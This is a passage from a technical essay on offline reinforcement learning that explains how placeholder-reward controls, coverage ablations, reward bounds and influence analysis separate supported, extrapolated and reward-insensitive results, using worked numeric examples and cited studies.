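Even a cautious guess at missing rewards, such as zero, can distort the comparison between actions. Suppose two actions both earn a reward of 1, and the log has 100 labelled examples of each, plus 300 unlabelled examples of the first. Setting the missing rewards to zero gives the first action an average reward of 0.25 and the second an average of 1. The learner will prefer the second action only because it has no unlabelled examples. But the extra 300 transitions also give better evidence of where the first action leads, which may outweigh the error in the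 reward.

When UDS works well, the success could come from the labelled rewards, the extra transitions, or positive bias in the data. Setting all the rewards to zero, including the labelled ones, would help distinguish these explanations. The score will fall if the labels contributed to it and stay the same if they did not.

This control is especially useful in ablations that delete labels. UDS replaces each deleted label with a zero, so deleting labels gradually turns the training reward into the placeholder. If performance stayed flat as labels were deleted, that would suggest the result is insensitive to the reward, not that the labels generalise well.

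### Estimating the bias of a log

Li and colleagues also propose a number for the positive bias of a log:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}$$

$\hat J^*$ is the estimated best achievable return. If it is 100 and the worst of the three wrong rewards gives a return of 80, the estimate is 100/(100 − 80) = 5. If the worst return is 0, the estimate is 1, and if it is 100 or more, the estimate is infinite. The estimate becomes more sensitive as the worst return approaches $\hat J^*$. Raising the worst return from 80 to 82 moves the estimate from 5 to about 5.6, but raising it from 96 to 98 doubles the estimate from 25 to 50, even though a difference of 2 points is often noise.

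The estimate also depends on the learner. With 100 as the best return, ATAC's worst score of 72.7 on Walker2d medium gives an estimate of 3.7, while CQL's worst score of 1.2 on the same data gives 1.01. CQL's estimate is low because CQL failed after the falls were deleted, so a low value doesn't prove that the data lack positive bias.

Tuning complicates these scores because it let the true reward influence the wrong-reward runs. For each log and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of pessimism on two seeds and kept the one with the best true score, except for the Decision Transformer, which they did not tune. On Hopper medium, they chose a setting of 10 for ATAC with the true reward, 100 with zero and random rewards, and 1 with the negated reward. Two seeds are also few for choosing a setting. With random rewards on Hopper medium-expert, PSPI averaged 101.1 in tuning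 but only 58.8 on the ten new seeds.

Their procedure estimates how well a learner can do when someone who knows the true reward sets its level of pessimism. An ablation is meant to show what the same training run would have produced without the relabelled reward, so the placeholder run should use the same settings. These figures are also specific to the logs used, because the bias depends on the logged behaviour and on how episodes end. Anyone using newer collections such as OGBench or Minari should therefore run the control there too.

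### Running the control at every level of coverage

In a coverage ablation, researchers should train with both the relabelled and the placeholder reward at every level of coverage, not only on the full log, because deleting data can change how well the placeholder policy performs. They should then score both policies with the true reward and plot the gap between them against the share of the log that remains.

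Suppose a log records every stage of a learner's training, and researchers delete the least skilled stages first. The scores below are invented.

| Share of log kept | Relabelled reward | Zero reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 81 | 55 | 26 |
| 30% | 79 | 70 | 9 |
| 15% | 80 | 78 | 2 |

With the relabelled reward, the score stays about the same as the data are cut from the full log to 15%. The relabelled reward adds 40 points over a placeholder reward with the full log but almost nothing with 15% of it, because the remaining data come from skilled policies and staying close to them is enough to reach that score. The relabelled reward could therefore have become much worse as data were removed without affecting the score.

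The data alone may also account for much of a published result. Roy and colleagues' TD3+BC agents scored 48.3 on a random fifth of the HalfCheetah medium log, the same as other researchers had reported for the full log. Li and colleagues' imitators scored 42.2 on the full log without using any reward. If TD3+BC would also score about 42 with a placeholder reward, only about 6 of its 48.3 points depend on the real reward. Thinning the log could then halve the reward's contribution while lowering the score by only about 3 points.

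If the placeholder and relabelled-reward curves fall by the same amount, the missing transitions are probably hurting the policy while the reward is still as useful as before. If only the relabelled-reward curve falls, the reward has lost its influence or become misleading. This can happen because the reward model was refitted or because the deleted transitions were the ones on which good and bad behaviour differ. A matched-size control needs its own placeholder runs, because random deletion usually leaves the mix of good and bad behaviour roughly unchanged.

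A near-zero gap between the policies trained with relabelled and placeholder rewards is hard to interpret when both score near the minimum, as with CQL on Walker2d medium, or near the maximum. A large gap shows that the relabelled reward improves on the placeholder, but not that it is accurate. Adding a curve for the true reward shows how much improvement is still possible, and training with a negated reward tests whether the learner can respond to rewards on that dataset.

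Both rewards should use the same subsamples. With the spreads in the earlier example of five subsamples and five seeds each, the gap has a standard error of 5.8 if the two rewards use separate subsamples. If they share subsamples and the choice of subsample affects both policies equally, that effect cancels and the standard error falls to 2.8. That would be small enough to distinguish the gap of 9 in the table above from zero.

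### Broader data and errors in the reward

Li and colleagues also conclude that broader data can make a learner more sensitive to errors in the reward, so collecting a large and varied log may not help. Earlier experiments found that broad data often lead to better policies when the reward is right. The two findings are compatible, and which matters more depends on how good the reward is.

Suppose a narrow log supports policies with true returns from 70 to 80, and a broad log supports policies with true returns from 10 to 100. A relabelled reward leads the learner to the best supported policy with probability $p$ and to the worst one otherwise. The expected return is $70+10p$ on the narrow log and $10+90p$ on the broad one, so the broad log gives a higher expected return only when $p>0.75$. At $p=0.9$, the broad log gives 91 and the narrow one 79. At $p=0.5$, the broad log gives 55 and the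 narrow one 75.

ATAC's Hopper scores follow this pattern. From the medium log to the medium-replay log, its score rises from 88.1 to 99.4 with the true reward and the falls deleted, but drops from 94.0 to 65.7 with a zero reward and from 91.5 to 48.1 with the negated reward. The logs also differ in size and quality, which weakens this evidence. The behaviour in medium-replay has an average score of 15.0, against 44.3 in medium, so a learner that ignores the reward has worse behaviour to imitate. A fair test would compare a broad and a narrow log of the same size and average return.

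Zero, random and negated rewards are also extreme cases. A fitted reward usually scores some behaviour correctly and the rest incorrectly. Li and colleagues leave learned rewards to future work. The scheduling experiment by Van Remmerden and colleagues is closer to that situation, because it used a cruder reward, under which broad data lost their clear advantage.

I therefore expect broad data to help when the relabelled reward has been checked against the true one, and to be risky otherwise.

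 Broad logs are also better for testing a relabelled reward, because a poor reward is then more likely to produce a visibly poor policy.

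## Telling supported results from extrapolated ones

A run with a placeholder reward tests whether the reward influenced the policy, but not whether the log contains evidence about the states and actions the policy reaches. A relabelled reward may beat the placeholder only because it sends the policy into a region with no data, where the predictions happen to be right. A coverage ablation can only remove existing data, so it needs to be combined with other tests to detect this.

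### What a result depends on

A result is supported if the logged data determines it, and extrapolated if it depends on rewards or values predicted where the log has little or no data. A result is reward-insensitive if it appears whatever rewards the data is labelled with. A supported result can also be reward-insensitive, because support concerns the evidence for a result, while reward-insensitivity concerns its cause.

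Two claims about the same policy can depend on different parts of the log. The claim that a policy reaches the goal in 60 steps depends only on the state-action pairs the policy visits, while the claim that no other policy is faster also depends on pairs it never visits. It isn't enough to check that the log contains a policy's first action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) gives an example with a starting state and two actions, left and right. The log contains both, and both are optimal if the agent acts well afterwards. But going right can lead to a state where the log contains no actions and some of the available actions are very bad. A learner without regularisation may go right even with infinite data, because both first actions have the same optimal value.

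The amount of data needed to support a claim depends on how precise the claim is. Ten noisy examples may be enough to show that an action is not disastrous, but not that it is slightly better than another.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose two environments differ in their transitions or rewards only at state-action pairs outside the support. The same behaviour policy, starting from the same states, is equally likely to produce any given log in either environment. Any procedure that uses only the log, such as training a policy, fitting a reward model or running an ablation, therefore produces each possible output with the same probability in both, so its output can't be used to determine which environment the log came from.

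*Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) proves a small case with two multi-player games. In the log, the first player always takes the same action, and that player's average payoff is 0.4 in both games. Switching to the unlogged action would give 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other. Any test that tries to identify the game from the log picks the second one with some probability $x$, which is the same in both games because the logs have the same distribution. The test is therefore wrong with probability $x$ in the first game and $1-x$ in the second, and one of these is at least one half. No test has a lower worst-case error than a coin toss, even with a larger log.

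Deleting data can't solve this problem, because if the full logs have the same distribution in both worlds, so do the thinned logs and the policies trained on them.

The two worlds are often not equally plausible, but the log can't change their relative odds. If a researcher thought one world nine times as likely as the other before seeing the log, the odds should still be nine to one afterwards. Acting on those odds may be sensible, as long as the report of the result makes clear that they came from outside the log.

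More data from the same behaviour policy would help only with pairs that are inside the support and missing by chance.

### When structure justifies a prediction

The argument works only if both worlds are possible, and knowledge about the environment can rule one of them out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes the case with no such knowledge, where each state has its own reward and the data contain no information about the reward in states the behaviour policy never visits. But if the reward is a linear function of one feature, any two candidate rewards that agree at two different values of that feature in the log also agree everywhere outside it.

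If a reward is written as a rule, and the rule is the true reward, its value is known for every state, logged or not. Environments consistent with the same log can then differ only in their transitions. With a fitted reward model, estimates of both transitions and rewards may be wrong outside the log.

Smooth dynamics can justify predictions about transitions that aren't in the log. If pushing a block with forces of 1 and 2 units moves it 1 and 2 centimetres, a force of 1.5 will probably move it about 1.5 centimetres. The prediction fails if a wall is in the way, and a log without any contact with the wall contains no evidence of it. The case for assuming such structure therefore has to come at least partly from outside the log, for instance from physics or a simulator's code.

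A weaker kind of structure is a small, known set of value functions that includes the right one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that this can be insufficient even when the log covers the optimal policy well.

In this construction, the agent first chooses between two actions. One earns 0.5 on average and the other $0.5+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ may be tiny. Each action leads through one of many intermediate states to its own final state, where the agent chooses again. The behaviour policy takes both first actions equally often, but always takes the same final action.

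| Final state | Logged action | One unlogged action | Other unlogged action |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the better first action | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| After the other first action | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The learner can't tell which unlogged action is which, because exchanging their rewards would leave the distribution of logs unchanged. This part of the proof is therefore a two-world argument. On average, the learner does best by choosing the logged final action. With that final action, it needs the better first action, which gives a total of $1.5+\Delta$, compared with 0.5 for the other.

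The learner has four candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right. The set is also Bellman complete, which means applying one step of the value equation to any candidate gives another function in the set. This doesn't help, because an agent with full knowledge could earn 1 in either final state. All the candidates therefore give the intermediate states the same value, although only half of those states lead to a reward of 1 through a logged action.

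The learner can find the better first action either by detecting the difference $\Delta$ in the immediate rewards or by finding an intermediate state that appears both at the end of one logged transition and at the start of another. The first method takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples, and the second takes on the order of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. With $\Delta=0.01$ and 100 million states, each takes about 10,000 samples, ignoring constants. A learner that guesses loses about 0.5 on average, which is fifty times $\Delta$.

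This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that a neural network will fail in a particular maze. Liu and colleagues also list conditions that are sufficient. An earlier theorem gives a guarantee under the same coverage if the value functions are linear in known features. Liu and colleagues add cases where the best action is clearly better than the rest, or where the objective penalises departures from a reference policy. A researcher who relies on structure should say which of these conditions applies, because fitting the log well with a flexible network doesn't establish any of them.

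### Three routes worked through

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between three routes, A, B and C, with feature values of 1, 2 and 3. The log contains 990 runs on A with an average reward of 0.6, ten runs on B with an average of 0.8, and none on C. The reward model is a straight line through the averages for A and B, so it rises by 0.2 per unit of the feature and predicts 1.0 for C. This prediction is twice B's average minus A's average, so B's average has the most weight in it, even though it comes from only ten runs. If B's average is 0.1 too high, the prediction for C is 0.2 too high.

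If researchers delete the runs on B, only one feature value remains and the slope can't be estimated. Fitting a constant instead gives 0.6 for every route. The prediction for C therefore falls by 0.4, even though the dataset had no runs on C before or after the deletion. A matched-size control removes ten of the 1,000 runs at random. About nine times in ten it removes no runs on B, and otherwise it nearly always removes only one, so the prediction for C stays near 1.0.

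Now compare two learners. One picks the route with the highest predicted reward. The other excludes unlogged routes and subtracts $1/\sqrt n$ from the average reward of a route with $n$ runs. On the full log this gives

$$0.6-\frac{1}{\sqrt{990}}\approx 0.568 \quad\text{for A,}\qquad 0.8-\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.484 \quad\text{for B}$$

so the learner with the penalty chooses A.

| Data and reward | Prediction for C | Choice without penalty | Choice with penalty |
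|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 1.0 | C | A |
| B deleted | 0.6 | tie | A |
| A thinned to 74 runs | 1.0 | C | B |
| Full log, every reward set to zero | 0 | tie | A |

The choice of C is extrapolated. The choice of A rests on 990 runs, so the claim that A earns about 0.6 is well supported. But the learner also chooses A with a zero reward, where A scores −0.03 and B scores −0.32, and with the negated reward, where A scores −0.63 and B scores −1.12. The choice of A is therefore supported by the data but doesn't depend on the relabelled reward. Some other rewards would change the choice, since the learner would choose B if B's average exceeded about 0.88, so placeholder controls can establish insensitivity only over the rewards that researchers try.

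The support for A also doesn't make it the best route. The ten runs on B suggest that B is better, and the log doesn't contain enough data to determine how good C is.

### What removal can and cannot reveal

A result that survives an ablation may still be extrapolated. The dataset contains no evidence about C, yet if researchers delete 900 of the runs on A, the straight line still predicts 1.0 for C and the learner without a penalty still chooses it.

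Deleting the logged data behind an extrapolated prediction often changes the prediction, as deleting B does here, but whether it does depends on how the model extrapolates. Suppose the researchers had forced the line through zero, which makes the reward proportional to the feature. The model would then predict 1.78 for C with B in the log and 1.80 without it, so the deletion would seem harmless. Yet this model is clearly wrong, because it predicts 1.18 for B when the observed average is 0.8, and deleting B removes the only evidence of that error.

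A result that changes with the dataset isn't necessarily extrapolated. The learner with the penalty switches from route A to route B when A falls to 74 runs, but both routes stay in the log throughout and only the density of the data changes.

A matched-size control separates the effect of how many runs are removed from the effect of where they are removed, but it does not separate density from support. Thinning A to 74 runs removes 916. Removing 916 at random instead leaves about 83 runs on A and one or none on B, and the learner still chooses A. The comparison shows that it matters where the runs were removed. To see that thinning left both routes in the log, researchers have to count the runs remaining on each.

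An extrapolation can be correct without any support in the log. If C earns 1.0, the learner without a penalty has found the best route, but it would have chosen C from the same log even if C earned 0.2. DOGE sometimes crossed the strips deleted from the AntMaze logs. Those crossings showed that its policy worked in that maze, but they didn't show that a way across could be inferred from the remaining data.

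A method's record of extrapolating correctly on other problems gives some reason to trust its extrapolations on a new one, but only to the extent that the new problem resembles the earlier ones.

### Distance to the logged pairs

The simplest additional test is to measure the distance from each state-action pair the policy uses to the nearest logged pairs. This takes little computation and can show where along a trajectory the policy leaves the data. In the three-route example, C is 1 unit from the nearest logged route, and deleting B increases that distance to 2 units.

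The distance to a logged state-action pair means little without a sensible unit. Two points on either side of a thin wall are close in a straight line but may be a hundred steps apart. Rewards can also change abruptly between neighbouring positions, for example when a rule gives 1 within half a metre of the goal and 0 elsewhere. A nearby logged pair is also weak evidence if it occurs only once.

Researchers can use the log itself to estimate how prediction error grows with distance from the logged data. They hide patches of the log, predict the rewards there from the rest, and record the error at each distance. For example, hiding B and predicting it from A gives an error of 0.2 at a distance of 1. This works best when the unlogged places resemble the hidden ones, which isn't guaranteed. If human operators avoided a place because it was dangerous, errors measured in ordinary places will underestimate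 the error there.

### The range of possible rewards

Researchers can calculate the lowest and highest rewards consistent with the data for an unlogged pair, instead of predicting one reward. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) do this for single decisions in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They split a policy's value into two parts. They estimate the part from logged situations as usual, and bound the part from situations where the behaviour policy never took the action.

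With rewards between 0 and 1, the crudest bound for each unlogged state-action pair is 0 to 1. This can still be informative if the policy seldom takes unlogged actions. Suppose a policy takes A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and only C is unlogged. If A and B contribute 0.58 to the policy's expected reward, the total lies between 0.58 and 0.68.

A limit $L$ on how fast the average reward can change with distance narrows the range. If $\hat r_j$ is the estimated reward at logged point $j$ and $d_j$ is its distance from the unlogged point, the unlogged reward $r$ satisfies

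$$\max_j\left(\hat r_j-L\,d_j\right)\;\le\; r\;\le\;\min_j\left(\hat r_j+L\,d_j\right)$$

The table applies this to C, with rewards again between 0 and 1.

| Limit on change per unit | Range for C, B in the log | Range for C, B deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none, the log contradicts the limit | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.0 |
| no limit | 0 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.0 |

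Deleting B widens the range under a limit of 0.2 or 0.3. It also makes a limit of 0.1 look acceptable, since the rewards of A and B no longer contradict it. A researcher who assumed that limit would get a narrow range that excludes 1.0, so missing data can hide a wrong assumption and make the conclusion look precise. The range also depends on where the unlogged point lies. With a limit of 0.3, a route halfway between A and B must earn between 0.65 and 0.75, a much narrower range than C's.

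An experiment by Khan and colleagues shows that a wrong limit can pass a check until the sample is large enough. They turned a classification dataset on yeast proteins into a decision problem and checked whether the fitted rewards satisfied various limits. The rewards satisfied a limit of 1 in 78.5% of samples of 1,000 records but only 0.2% of samples of 2,000. They satisfied a limit of 2 in at least 99.5% of samples up to 5,000 records, but only 10.6% of samples of 10,000. Limits of 3 or more passed every time, which doesn't prove that they were correct.

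Some of the width of the bounds remains even with infinite data, because more runs on A and B only determine the rewards of A and B. The bounds also become much looser over many steps. After an unlogged action, the next state may be unknown as well, and with $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the value from that state could be anywhere between 0 and 100. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about transitions too.

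Researchers can use the bounds to choose a policy by its worst case. In the example, C's lower bound never exceeds 0.6, because the log rules out limits below 0.2. A learner that takes the average of 0.8 as B's value would therefore choose B over C. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) uses the same principle in a method that adopts a new policy only if its lowest possible value is at least the known value of the existing one.

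Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, applied worst-case choice to 1,891 criminal cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a fixed scoring rule flags some arrested people as at raised risk of committing a new violent crime. Because the rule has no random element, the data include no outcomes for the same case scored differently, and many models fit the data equally well. When they gave new violent crimes a low enough weight, the method could safely classify more people as lower risk, but with a high weight it fell back on the existing rule. It did so because the data couldn't guarantee an improvement, so the result doesn't show that the existing rule was best.

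### Retraining inside the support

Another test is to repeat the training with the policy restricted to logged actions. If the original policy scores 80 and the restricted one scores 50, the difference probably comes from something outside the log. If both score 80, the log contains enough data for a policy that good, although the original policy may still have reached its score in a different way that relies on something outside the data.

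A logged action can lead to a state with no logged actions, as the example with left and right showed. Researchers should remove such actions as well as the unlogged ones, then check whether that has created new dead ends further back. They should keep actions that lead to true endings, such as reaching the goal.

The confined run also removes the value errors at unlogged actions. *Beyond OOD State Actions* (2023) describes how these errors grow as value updates and policy updates alternate. So a low score for the original policy and a higher score after confinement suggests harmful extrapolation.

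With continuous actions, the experimenter has to decide how close an action must be to a logged one to count as logged. A strict threshold may exclude good actions and a loose one allows extrapolation again, so several thresholds are worth trying. Confining the policy to logged actions also pulls it more strongly towards the logged behaviour, and the confined policy needs its own placeholder run. In the three-route example, confinement without a penalty leads to B. The reward does determine that choice, but B's advantage is based on only ten runs.

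### The influence of single transitions

A result can be formally inside the support and still depend on one odd record. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for such records when estimating the value of a fixed policy from a log. The influence of transition $j$ is the change in the estimated value $\hat v$ when that transition is removed, as a share of the original estimate:

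$$\tilde I_j=\frac{|\hat v_{-j}-\hat v|}{|\hat v|}$$

Recomputing the estimate with each transition removed in turn would take too long, so they derive exact formulas for several estimators. One estimator values a state-action pair by averaging over its logged neighbours. With $N$ neighbours, removing one directly changes the average by that neighbour's difference from the average, divided by $N-1$. The removal also has an indirect effect through earlier transitions whose values depend on the removed one. Influence is therefore largest for transitions that are unusual, have few neighbours and lie on a path the policy takes.

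Suppose eight of the ten runs on B succeed with a reward of 1 and two fail with a reward of 0. Removing one failed run raises the average from 0.8 to 0.89, an influence of 11%. Removing one successful run lowers it by about 3%. The 5% threshold that Gottesman and colleagues use therefore flags the two failed runs. For the extrapolated value of C, the influence of each failed run rises to about 18%, because the prediction doubles B's error.

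One suggestion is to have a domain expert examine the flagged transitions. No expert is needed if a flagged transition leads to a state where the log has no neighbours for the policy's next action, because the policy can't be evaluated from that log. In a cancer simulator, this check identified a log on which the estimate was wrong by 38%. On a fuller log with no flagged transitions, the error was below 1%.

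Their medical case uses intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommends the most common treatment among the 50 most similar logged situations. They estimated its value on 346 patient trajectories with 6,863 transitions. The reward was a rule based on the next blood pressure reading, so this is one of the few studies here with something like a relabelled reward.

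The analysis flagged six transitions. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp fall in blood pressure and no treatment, although the patient was alert and the readings before and after were normal. An intensive-care doctor judged the reading to be a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. After the researchers replaced the reading with the last normal value, the transition was no longer influential. In another flagged transition, the recorded treatment came one step too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. Moving the treatment one step earlier removed the excess influence.

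Low influence shows only that the estimate is stable when any single transition is removed. If all ten runs on B had earned exactly 0.8, removing any one would change nothing, but removing all ten would lower the prediction for C by 40%. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) addresses this problem in ordinary statistical studies by looking for small groups of observations that reverse a conclusion when removed together.

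The test result can also look better when the data get worse. Once B is gone, no remaining run changes the constant prediction of 0.6 by more than about 0.1%, so the test flags nothing, even though C is now further from any data. The effective sample size can be misleading in the same way after a deletion.

Influence also depends on the estimator and the reward. On the same cancer data, three estimators based on importance weights gave different lists of the five most influential trajectories. In a simple navigation task, transitions in a sparse region had almost no influence because they led to no reward. Relabelling the rewards could make those transitions influential, so the analysis has to be repeated afterwards.

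These calculations apply to a fixed policy. Retraining a neural network without one transition can change the result because training is noisy. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes an approach suited to this problem, which is to study how data change the distribution of outcomes over many training runs instead of the outcome of a single run.

### A few new runs or labels

New data from the unlogged region can answer questions that the other tests leave open. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1, and C averages 1.0 in one possible world and 0.2 in another. In the second world, the probability that five runs on C all earn 1 is about 0.03%. Showing that C is better than B, which averages 0.8, takes at least 14 successes in a row, because C would still produce 13 in a row more than 5% of the time if its true average were also 0.8.

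Zhang and colleagues give a formula for how much one more label would reduce the uncertainty of a linear reward model. Let $\phi_C$ be the features of the route we want to know about and $\phi$ those of the route we label. With $\Lambda$ as the matrix of labelled features, the squared uncertainty about C falls by

$$\frac{\left(\phi_C^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi\right)^2}{1+\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$$

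If each route has two features, a constant of 1 and its feature value, and the ridge penalty is 1, the squared uncertainty about C is 0.334. One more labelled run on C lowers it by 0.083, compared with 0.026 for a run on B and less than a millionth for a run on A. By this formula, a run on C is the most useful even if the reward is linear. If the reward isn't linear, a run on C can also show that the line was wrong, whereas no number of runs on A and B would test the linear assumption at C.

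Researchers can't use C if they can label old transitions but not collect new ones. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) and the method of Zhang and colleagues both choose which states in an existing log to label. Researchers can use these labels to check whether the reward model is wrong about logged behaviour, but not to find out where an unlogged action leads.

New runs should concentrate on the points where the policy goes outside the data, since a few runs from convenient starting states may never reach them. Success at those points shows that the policy works in the situations tested, but not that the same model's predictions will be accurate for the next goal. In medicine and other risky settings, researchers may have to avoid trying the unlogged action, in which case they can report only a range of possible values.

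### From evidence to conclusions

No single test separates the three kinds of result, but combining tests narrows down what a researcher can claim. The rows below apply when the score comes from the true reward and the differences exceed the noise between subsamples and seeds.

| Pattern of evidence | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The log has dense data on every pair that the policy uses, and the relabelled reward beats the placeholder | The policy's performance is supported, and the relabelled reward contributed to it. Other policies may still be better. |
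| The log has dense data on every pair that the policy uses, but placeholder and negated rewards do as well | The behaviour is supported and reward-insensitive. The score is not evidence for the relabelled reward. |
| The score survives every removal, but the policy uses unlogged pairs | The result is extrapolated. Its stability shows only that the predictions didn't change enough to alter the score. |
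| The score falls after a regional cut but not after the matched-size control, and the region keeps some data | The result depends on the density of data in that region. This is not evidence of extrapolation. |
| The score falls equally after a regional cut and its matched-size control | The smaller amount of data is enough to explain the fall. The test gives no evidence that the region matters. |
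| The policy is ahead even with the lowest possible unlogged rewards | The policy is better if the assumptions behind the bounds hold. |
| The ranges for two policies overlap | The bounds alone don't settle which policy is better. |
| A policy confined to the support scores as well as the original | The log supports a policy that good. The original may still have extrapolated. |
| One transition, or a small group, changes the estimate substantially | The estimate is fragile until someone has checked those records or collected more like them. |
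| New runs succeed where the policy leaves the log | The extrapolation was right in the cases tested. The original log still didn't support it. |
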